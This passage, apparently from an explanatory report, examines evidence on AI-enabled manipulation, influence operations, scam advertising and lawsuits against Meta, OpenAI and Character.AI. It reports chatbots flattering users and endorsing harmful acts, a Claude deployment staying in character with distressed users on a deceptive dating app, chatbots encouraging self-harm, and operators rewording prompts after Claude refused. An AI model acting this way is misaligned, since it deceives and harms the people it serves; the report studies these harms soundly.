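The last row is the least certain. It assumes that a click costs $1.72, which is what the largest publicly known advertiser paid, and anyone who paid less did better. The study also found that 82 per cent of 102 advertisers made no sales from their ChatGPT adverts. This is weaker evidence against the adverts than it seems, because at a purchase rate of 0.37 per cent a shop with 100 visits would still have a 69 per cent chance of selling nothing. The paper is a first version and covers only online shops, whose customers may read about a product in ChatGPT and buy it elsewhere later. Osmundson (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast*, also warns advertisers that comparisons with Google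 can mislead them. Still, ChatGPT adverts led to far fewer purchases per visit, whatever the clicks cost.

Advertisers who notice will offer less for each click, while OpenAI needs to earn more. According to figures in the study, a free user costs the company about $5 a year in computing and brings in about $1 from adverts, while its projections imply advert revenue of about $40 per free user in 2030. OpenAI can try to close the gap by matching adverts better to the conversation or by showing more of them. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that in October the company confirmed it was testing adverts that appear while ChatGPT is working on a reply.

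Schulze also raises the possibility of integrating adverts more closely into the answers. This could be tempting because, in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, instructing the model to persuade sold far more sponsored books than placing them at the top of the list. If the same holds for ChatGPT, a few lines in the system prompt would achieve far more for OpenAI than the modest gain it could get from years of rearranging its adverts.

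OpenAI also has good reasons to resist. Visitors who follow ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations buy much more readily than those who click its adverts, probably in part because they trust the advice, and selling recommendations would erode that trust. Adverts also bring in a small fraction of OpenAI's revenue, so a scandal that drove away subscribers could cost more than the adverts earn. These reasons look strong while adverts remain a small part of the business, but they would weaken if adverts brought in anywhere near $40 a user.

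### What happens out of view

OpenAI's account of its adverts shows how little outsiders learn about a company's internal metrics. In March 2026 it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the adverts, and it cited both results as reasons to expand to other countries. It did not say how it measures trust. A low dismissal rate could mean that people find the adverts useful, scroll past without looking, or mistake them for advice.

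Companion app companies have published even less. If PolyBuzz has A/B tested its chatbots' replies to users who say goodbye, its managers know how many extra minutes the guilt appeals add and have decided to keep them. If it hasn't, they may not know the appeals exist. The two situations call for different remedies, but De Freitas and colleagues would have recorded the same replies in both.

Observation also stops when the user closes the app. The audit of farewells could not record later effects such as poor sleep, and the shops' data end at checkout, so they don't show whether customers later regretted a purchase. Even Anthropic, which had the full conversations, learned of regret only when users returned and said so in the chat. To measure later effects, researchers would have to follow consenting people, rather than accounts, for months and compare them with similar people who used a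 different version of the product.

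## Observing influence campaigns and fraud

Some harm comes from people who use chatbots to deceive others. OpenAI and Anthropic search their logs for such customers, ban them and describe the most notable cases in public threat reports. A provider can see a customer plan a campaign and write its posts. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges that the provider can no longer follow the campaign itself once the material is published, and then has to rely on outside researchers, other platforms and the press.

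Both companies rate a campaign's spread on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a campaign at level 1 stays within one community or platform, while one at level 6 provokes a policy change or other concrete action, such as violence. None of the five campaigns in OpenAI's 2024 report scored above 2.

### Influence sold as a service

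A client who wants to sway opinion secretly can hire a firm to do it. LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, used Claude to fill about 70 websites that posed as local newsrooms. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and adapted others from real journalists' work, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented reporters, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them.

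Anthropic could not establish who paid. The sites took different political sides in different countries, which suggests that there were several clients. The 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo mostly supported its government, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work. Using an agency helps keep clients from being identified, because their names need not appear in the articles or in the instructions to the chatbot.

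The operators exposed their network on 11 September 2025, when its supposedly independent sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Most of the articles attracted little visible interest, and Anthropic rated the campaign 2.

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold a more elaborate service. It used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake X accounts, a fake news site and voter targeting for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Claude refused some requests, but the operator softened the wording and continued. Anthropic found the account through its own detection systems and rated this campaign 2 as well.

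The platform's dashboard counted the likes and views that its own fake accounts produced, and recorded millions for one senior official. Someone also requested a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account, though this doesn't show that he knew about it. Clients can't observe whether voters have changed their minds, so the firm gives them these counts instead, which it can raise whenever it likes. Clients who trust the dashboard may keep paying for a campaign that persuades nobody.

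An ordinary marketing business can easily take on political work of this kind. In Kenya, one operator had Claude write tweets in batches of 50 that looked like spontaneous praise for a government minister, and used the same template to promote shops. Anthropic found the account after a tip from OpenAI and gave the campaign a rating of 1.

Outsiders find some cases without access to any logs. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted comments for the news site *The Wire by Acutus* about an AI bill. Tyler Johnston reports in Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that he could find no such journalist publicly connected with the site. He concluded that AI generated its articles, some of which attacked critics of the AI industry. He also found links to Targeted Victory, a political consultancy,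 and through it to a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on American elections) that he associates with OpenAI. He says only that the fund "appears" to be paying for the site, and outsiders can seldom say more when a campaign runs through a consultant.

### Campaigns with a ready-made audience

The two highest-rated campaigns in the 2026 reports appear to involve Politology, a Russian organisation descended from the Wagner mercenary group's influence operations.

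One campaign was in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write material for Radio Lengo Songo. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, Wagner had created and funded the station in 2017. The operator also used Claude to draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, to score the staff's articles, and to recommend whom to dismiss. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants, which was meant to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Anthropic found the account after a tip from the investigators and rated the campaign 4 because the station broadcast the material every day.

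The other campaign was in Latin America, where Russian operators ran a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents, which they passed off as leaks, and to write scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of their false stories spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them. OpenAI rated the campaign 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

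It is unclear how much ChatGPT contributed to that success. The operators mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI usually did not see them creating campaign material. Such reports are weak evidence of success because people writing to their boss have a reason to exaggerate, and the official denials are better evidence.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also describes an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT to help produce articles and social media comments. The operators published nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The comments received few likes, views or replies. The articles had a much better chance of finding readers because they appeared in publications that people already followed, though nobody knows how many of those followers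 read them.

The operators of all three campaigns depended on something AI could not generate, such as a radio station, a staff of real researchers or an editor willing to publish a writer they didn't know.

### Are only the failures caught?

Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence campaigns in its report. One scored 1, three scored 2, three scored 3 and one scored 4. Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. Either such campaigns usually fail, or AI companies mostly catch the ones that would have failed anyway.

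Anthropic says it stopped several campaigns before they could build an audience. If so, their low reach is partly a result of its intervention. It says the same of the LKM network, but that explanation is less convincing because the network's sites had at least eleven weeks to find readers and mostly didn't. The sites were publishing by 11 September, and the report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards.

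Many of the operators were also careless. Members of Iranian propaganda bodies hid their location but named their employers in conversations with Claude. A Russian campaign built around a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, published an article about Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for "traffic light" that no German or English writer would choose. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that investigators uncovered the whole operation by following its AI-generated posts. More careful operators might not leave such evidence, and AI companies have no records to search when operators run an open model on their own computers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that one Chinese strategy for covert operations emphasises such models.

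Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 100 campaigns work. If investigators catch half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they expose 40 failures and 2 successes. The success rate among exposed campaigns is then about 5 per cent, although the true rate is 20 per cent.

Exposed campaigns can also overrepresent successes, because a campaign that reaches millions gives journalists and fact-checkers more chances to notice it. If one campaign in five succeeds, and investigators catch 60 per cent of the successes and 30 per cent of the failures, a third of the exposed campaigns will be successes. AI companies' detection systems probably underrepresent successes and the press probably overrepresents them, so counting exposed campaigns can't establish how often campaigns succeed.

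One problem with the ratings is that the same score can mean different things in Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports. Anthropic gave a 3 to a fake-news operation in Bangladesh because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. OpenAI gave the Burke Institute a low 3 because there were some signs that it had reached real people. Its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

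A campaign does not always need a large audience. Anthropic linked one account to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The account's user wrote testimony about the war in Sudan that did not mention the Emirates, for two people to deliver as independent witnesses at the United Nations Human Rights Council. If the testimony persuaded a few diplomats, that could matter more than a million views. The summary of Anthropic's report describes the testimony as delivered, but the case study says the company could not confirm that it reached its audience. In another case, OpenAI rated the public part of a campaign at the low end of level 2 but had too little evidence to judge its covert approaches to individuals.

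AI companies also choose which cases to publish. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes a Chinese campaign against American data centres, and the news site CyberScoop points out that OpenAI is not a neutral party, since it is raising money to build them. OpenAI nonetheless reported that the campaign got little or no engagement, and it did not claim that foreign propaganda was behind Americans' opposition to data centres.

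The best evidence that mass posting has little effect comes from comparisons within a single campaign, like the Iranian one, because these comparisons do not depend on which campaigns investigators catch. Experiments with political chatbots show larger effects, but the researchers supplied the audience. We can learn much less from the exposed campaigns about covert work aimed at a few people, whose success nobody has measured.

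### Fraud run as a business

Low reach is less reassuring when the aim is fraud, because a fraudster needs only a few victims. Suppose that one target in 200 hands over $600. If each conversation costs $5 in wages, the fraudster spends $1,000 to earn $600 and gives up. If an AI chatbot is just as persuasive as the person it replaces but costs only 50 cents per conversation, the fraudster spends $100 and makes a $500 profit.

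Much of this fraud comes from organised groups. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and impersonation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker.

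The most detailed case involves a studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. The apps promised human matches, but about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The personas generated about 2.36 million messages, or about 94 per person. Users had a message quota and had to buy more messages with in-app coins once they used it up, so the studio earned more the longer people talked.

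The studio also hired real people to do what Claude could not, and paid them per message, video call or social media follow. A user who doubted a match could therefore ask for a video call and see a real person.

Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception, because the fraud lay in what the studio had told its users elsewhere. Training a model to refuse is therefore a limited safeguard, since the same conversation could be legitimate on an app that admitted its characters were artificial. But Claude did not always act on the warning signs it had. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, some with users who disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

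The studio could not have operated without other companies. Apple and Google distributed its apps, which concealed some of their functions during review. Payment processors could handle purchases made outside the stores, and resellers supplied access to Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. Each of these companies normally earns more when its customers do more business, honest or not. Anthropic does not report what the studio earned, and Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe AI-assisted scams are.

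### What Meta earned from scam adverts

Far more is known about the income of one intermediary, Meta. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, based on internal documents from the company's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions, written between 2021 and 2025. The documents cover all scam adverts, not only those made with AI, but they show how a company that carries fraud weighed the cost of stopping it.

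Late in 2024, Meta projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, according to the prize-winning report reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The report also gives Meta's estimate that its users saw 15 billion scam adverts a day. Meta classed these as "higher risk", meaning that they showed clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. That is roughly an eighth of a cent per advert, so the income depends on volume. Meta's platforms played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States, according to 2LT's *Meta displaying ads for a third of successful scams in U.S* (2025).

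Meta's automated systems banned an advertiser only if they calculated at least a 95 per cent probability that it was committing fraud. Below that threshold, Meta charged advertisers it suspected of fraud higher prices, a policy that PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads* calls a "penalty bid" programme.

If Meta banned 100 advertisers that its systems rated 90 per cent likely to be frauds, and those estimates were accurate, it would remove ninety frauds and ten honest businesses. Protecting the honest businesses is a reason to set a high threshold for bans, but a high threshold also leaves the frauds on the platform. Charging these advertisers more may drive some frauds away, but those that take the most from their victims can best afford the higher prices, and Meta then earns more from each advert they place.

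The documents also describe how Meta's advertising system tended to show more scam adverts to people who had clicked on one. Given the incentives, we would expect this from any system that selects adverts by expected clicks, even if nobody intended to target gullible people.

Meta executives proposed cutting the share of revenue from scams and illegal goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent in 2025 and 5.8 per cent by 2027. But a 2025 document recorded concern that abrupt cuts could upset the company's business projections, and managers were told not to take enforcement action that would cost more than a set amount of revenue. On this account, the people responsible for enforcement at Meta could stop fraudulent advertisers up to that limit, whereas the people who noticed the fault at OpenAI in April 2025 had no power to stop the launch.

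Fines gave Meta little reason to move faster. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam adverts that carried a higher legal risk.

Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams" and called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits*, which quotes his reply, adds that Meta would not disclose how much it had actually earned from scam adverts.

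Stone's objection to the estimate has some merit, because the $16 billion also covers things like illegal gambling and dubious health products, and outsiders have seen only the documents that reached Reuters. But Meta's staff made these estimates for the company's own use and had no obvious reason to inflate them. Even half the projection would be $8 billion, several times the largest fine Meta expected.

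Sandeep Abraham, a former safety investigator at Meta, told Reuters that regulators wouldn't tolerate banks profiting from fraud and shouldn't tolerate it in technology companies. A company that had to hand over its income from fraudulent adverts, or repay the victims, would have a financial reason, now missing, to lower its threshold for banning advertisers.

### Enforcement across borders

Governments would often have to act across borders to punish the people behind these schemes. The firm that targeted Malaysian voters was in Istanbul, and the dating studio that targeted users in the United States was in China. Scam advertising crosses borders too. The publication Indicator reports that, in an internal Meta study, nearly 30 per cent of adverts from advertisers based in China broke at least one of Facebook's policies.

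Some operators also work for governments. According to OpenAI, a private technology company with provincial governments as clients probably ran the Chinese campaign against American data centres. Officials who commission such work have no reason to prosecute the firm that does it.

AI companies can close accounts and share information with the authorities and one another, but bans are easy to get round. The Bangladeshi operator went through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects whoever was behind them to try again. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the Burke Institute's website was still publishing after OpenAI exposed it, and still listed UNICEF as a partner although UNICEF denied it.

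A fraudster can replace a chatbot account in minutes, but may struggle to replace a payment processor, a place in an app store or access to Facebook's users. The companies that control those services are therefore better able than AI developers to put a fraudster out of business, but they stand to lose revenue by doing so.

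## Lawsuits and internal documents

The public knows what Meta expected to earn from scam adverts because Reuters obtained Meta's internal documents. A lawsuit can uncover such documents without a leak. During discovery, the stage before a trial, each side can require the other to hand over relevant messages, targets and test results, and lawyers can question executives under oath. Researchers who study a chatbot by opening an account and talking to it have far less access.

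Records from a lawsuit vary in their strength as evidence. An internal email is evidence of what its author knew or wanted at the time. A complaint, which opens the case, lists what the plaintiff hopes to prove. A verdict comes only after both sides have argued over the evidence. Cases about chatbots have produced many complaints, but few internal documents and almost no findings.

### Social media as the precedent

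The states now suing chatbot companies took their approach from earlier lawsuits against social media companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms from liability for what their users post. Fortune (2026) explains that the states avoided this defence by suing Meta over its own product design, business practices and public statements. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, sorts their allegations into three groups: Meta misled people about the risks of Facebook and Instagram, used features that led minors to use the platforms compulsively, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

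The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) describes documents from the federal case in California, which also covers claims by hundreds of school districts. A user-experience specialist at Meta allegedly told a colleague that Instagram "is a drug" and that directives from the top were all about making people come back. In a 2016 email about live video, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that telling parents about their teenagers' broadcasts would "probably ruin the product from the start".

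The email is better evidence than the specialist's message. Its author had the power to decide, and he gave a commercial reason for keeping parents uninformed, though he was writing about one feature a decade ago. The message is good evidence that someone inside Meta felt pressure to increase use, but a chat between colleagues can't establish that Instagram works on the brain like a drug.

The plaintiffs also allege in their brief that Meta's researchers found "severe" problematic use among 3.1 per cent of Facebook users and "mild" problematic use among 55 per cent, but that the company published only the first figure, as an upper bound. Zuckerberg allegedly pointed out that 3 per cent of billions is still millions of people. The omission may be less damning than it looks, because "mild" problems may include a lot of ordinary habit, but readers of the published research couldn't judge that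 without the second figure.

The companies argued in court that the First Amendment protects their editorial decisions. New Mexico won the first jury verdict against Meta over child safety, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. By October 2026, plaintiffs had won $942 million from Meta on consumer-protection claims, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

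### What Meta agreed to

The states' federal trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026 and was due to run until October. On 26 August Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, which is why some reports give a total of $18 billion, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains. The judge approved the main agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

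Some of the terms depend on whether rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar ones. The figures below come from *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

| Term | Meta alone | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for users aged 13 to 17 | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram | 1 hour on each platform |
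| Night block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Duration of these limits | 5 years | 10 years |
| Payment to the states | $12.2 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Minnesota calls the daily limit a "hard cap", but the California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), describes it as a default that a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, offer them a feed that doesn't use personal data, improve its age checks and answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An injunction bars Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features.

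*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes how the states will check Meta's compliance. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal messages, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but can ignore the auditor's other recommendations. The states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents probably won't see them. The settlement also doesn't restrict infinite scroll. In *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026), Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, says the agreement "allows Meta to define harm".

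Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Meta (2026) presented the deal as a continuation of its earlier work for teenagers and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, since teenagers move between dozens of apps a day. This argument serves Meta's interests, but it is sound. A company that sends teenagers away after two hours may lose them to a competitor, and the contingent terms are an attempt to remove that disadvantage. The states also planned for new competitors. If a new app attracts at least 5 million teenagers for half an hour a day over four months, the condition that rivals have joined could stop being met.

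The payment is a weaker incentive than its size suggests. Spread over ten years, $17.1 billion comes to $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta's shares rose about 1 per cent on the day. Meta hasn't published the figures needed to tell whether the sum exceeds what it earned from teenagers' compulsive use. Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms were too soft, and New Mexico's attorney general told Gioino that they fell short of what his state had already won.

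### The states against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In an 83-page complaint, the state alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits on 14 October.

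According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states' main allegation is that OpenAI assured the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harming people. They say these false reassurances included the company's largely abandoned non-profit status, an unkept pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings on its app. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children.

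The states' claim closest to manipulation is that OpenAI used flattery and simulated emotion to increase engagement and make users dependent. The April 2025 update supports part of this claim, since OpenAI admitted that the update flattered people and employees said that it brought more users back. But nobody has published evidence that OpenAI intended the flattery to make users dependent.

A court may not need to settle that question. Under many consumer-protection laws, a state can win by proving that a company's statements misled people, whether or not the company meant them to. This makes the claims about safety assurances easier to prove than the claim of deliberate manipulation. Specific assurances are easier to test than general ones. A judge can compare an age rating with the app's messages to 13-year-olds, but if a state challenges a general assurance that a product is "safe", OpenAI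 can reply that nobody understands the word to mean perfect.

In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, OpenAI said that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users that many rivals lack. It added that rules should apply to the whole industry, not to one company.

The eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI are not independent pieces of evidence, because the states share lawyers and long passages of their complaints are identical. Nagle (2026), in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety*, notes that the states accuse the company of concealing ChatGPT's risks, which implies that it knew about them. Discovery could test this better than any outside study, because it could reveal what OpenAI's staff had measured and written before each launch. The cases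 were filed in October, so they have probably not reached that stage.

British Columbia also sued OpenAI in September. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California sued on 16 November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims and of being a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that harms the community at large. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas sued over harmful advice and a product it calls addictive to children. OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. As of early December 2026, the states' claims were all still allegations, with no verdicts.

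### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, including celebrities and romantic partners. Sewell Setzer III, who used the service, died by suicide at 14. In 2024 his mother sued the company, alleging that his conversations with one of its chatbots had contributed to his death. Character.AI argued that the right to free speech covered the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument so early in the case and let most of the lawsuit proceed.

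The court decided only that the claims could succeed if true. No jury considered whether they were true, because Character.AI and Google, which the mother had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. Stan reports that courts have also rejected attempts to use Section 230 to protect chatbots. That defence applies poorly to chatbots because their replies are not posts by other users.

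Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, and in October the state's attorney general revealed parts of the complaint that had been blacked out. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) relays examples from 2025. One chatbot insulted a user who was worried about their weight and told them to starve themselves for a week or two. Another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. Kentucky says some of the users were children but doesn't give their ages.

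If these transcripts are genuine, they are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote. They don't show whether the user had asked for a cruel character, how common such replies were, or what happened to the person afterwards. The complaint also describes a March 2025 email to Character.AI's help centre, in which a user reported that a chatbot had mocked their mental health and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. This email is more useful for judging the company because it is evidence that the company had received a warning. Kentucky's lawyers could ask who opened it, who else saw it and what they did.

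Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users in crisis. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't. The changes may well have helped, but they are weak evidence of the company's earlier conduct. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later repairs as proof of negligence, since that would punish companies for fixing their products. Kentucky's case is still open.

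### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which contained more than 200 pages of internal rules for staff and contractors on which chatbot replies to treat as acceptable. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though they forbade it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed false statements as long as the chatbot acknowledged they were false. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

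Meta confirmed the document was real. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. The company declined to release the revised rules. Later that month, it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

Several departments had approved the rules, so Meta could not blame them on one employee. Calling them a mistake doesn't explain how so many reviewers missed it. The document doesn't establish how often chatbots flirted with children, because it set the limits of acceptable replies and described those replies as not necessarily ideal.

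The people at OpenAI who noticed the fault in April 2025 couldn't stop the launch, so giving reviewers a veto would have helped. A veto wouldn't have helped at Meta, where people whose job was to object gave their approval. Those reviewers needed different instructions or more independence from the product they were reviewing. No court has ruled on the rules themselves, and the terms that the attorneys general announced in August 2026 cover feeds, filters and time limits but not chatbots.

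### Four conditions behind the harm

The records provide fairly good evidence that growth targets played a role. At Meta, the specialist's message about directives from the top is consistent with the states' account that the company designed for compulsive use. For OpenAI, the best evidence is the October 2025 memo that set a target for daily users, which became public through the press. Neither record includes a document in which someone approves a specific manipulative feature because it will help meet a target. Zuckerberg's email about live video comes closest, but it concerns what parents would learn rather than how the product affected their children.

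It is harder to establish that people gave warnings but lacked the authority to act on them. Discovery often turns up warnings, because people put them in writing, but it less often shows why nothing happened, since a manager who ignores a message leaves no record of it. Kentucky's help-centre email is an example. The accounts of OpenAI's launch in April 2025 are stronger evidence on this point than anything in the lawsuits, because several employees described both the warning and the decision that followed.

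There is good evidence that age checks on social media are weak. According to slides summarising internal YouTube documents, accounts that broke its rules on minors stayed active for an average of 938 days before the company detected them. YouTube says it uses several tools and acts on every under-age account it finds. Platforms also have an incentive to keep checks weak, because they may have to remove or restrict each child they identify. The claim that OpenAI's age checks are weak is so far an allegation. Companies can fairly object that stricter checks may require everyone to give up some privacy.

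Safety claims used as marketing are the easiest of the four to document, because the company made them in public. The dispute is about what the company knew at the time. The 3.1 per cent figure is a useful model because the plaintiffs could compare a published number with an unpublished one. No comparable evidence has yet emerged about a chatbot company.

### Chosen quotations and untested claims

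YouTube called the slides about its under-age accounts "a cherry-picked view of a much larger safety framework". Plaintiffs do choose their quotations. Suppose a company's staff write a million messages about a product, and one in 10,000 sounds terrible out of context. Lawyers who can search them all will find 100, enough to fill a brief even if the company is careful. How much a message proves therefore depends on who wrote it, whether that person had the authority to make decisions, and whether the company then did what the message describes. An approved rulebook is much stronger evidence by these criteria than an informal chat.

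Companies also select what they disclose, since they can withhold confidential exchanges with their lawyers. Law360 reports that the judge in Meta's case raised concerns about how the company was handling this privilege. If one side presents only part of a conversation at trial, the other can correct this by producing the rest.

A settlement ends that process. Zuckerberg had been expected to testify in Oakland. The court also cancelled a September deadline for filing exhibits, according to ComplexDiscovery, so some of the evidence may never become public. The decision to settle is also weak evidence of guilt. The four states whose claims were on trial wanted roughly $200 billion, according to Calvert. A company that saw only a one in ten chance of losing that much would face an expected loss of $20 billion, and might pay $17 billion to avoid the risk. Thousands of suits by individuals and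 school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), and some may test the same claims.

The people in these cases are unusual too, because lawyers choose clients who have suffered terribly and kept the transcripts. Like the crises that Hill and Valentino-DeVries collected, these cases have no comparison group, so they can't prove that the chatbot caused the harm or show how common the harm is. But a single case can prove that a safety assurance was false if the company had promised that its product would never respond as it did.

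Milder harm rarely reaches the courts. No lawyer would take the case of Ruth, the widow with the companion chatbot, over lost sleep and a monthly fee. A state could sue on behalf of thousands of people like her, but its investigators would first have to learn about them, and Ruth is unlikely to complain because she thinks the chatbot is fond of her.

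## Social norms: surveys, user preferences and a disputed experiment

Users can punish a company without a lawyer by leaving it for a rival. But this restrains manipulation only if they notice it and mind enough to leave. Experiments suggest that many people like being flattered by a chatbot and object to hidden adverts mainly once someone points them out.

### A preference for flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side. They gave the models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They then counted the replies that explicitly endorsed what the person had done or planned to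 do.

The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over the three sets, because people's rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. On that reading, people endorsed 39 per cent of the actions in the advice requests and the models endorsed about 87 per cent. The models also sided with the author in 51 per cent of the Reddit posts. The rates for the advice requests and harmful acts exclude the many replies that took no clear side, but the researchers found the same pattern when they included them.

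Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect of such replies on 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them wrong, and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot felt 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to a critical one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

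People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted their source more, and rated themselves about 13 per cent more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. In one experiment, participants told that an AI had written the reply thought less of the advice than those told that a human had, but it influenced them just as much.

The comparison may make flattery look somewhat more attractive than it is. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people enjoy being scolded, and the experiments included no neutral adviser. In the live chats, nobody had established who was right, so the flattering chatbot may sometimes have been correct. The imagined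 disputes are better evidence that flattery misleads people.

### Why competition may not correct it

Competition improves a product when customers can recognise a bad one and switch, but chatbot users prefer the flattering version that distorts their judgement. A company that made its chatbot franker could expect lower ratings and fewer return visits. Training on thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did in April 2025, would push the model back towards flattery.

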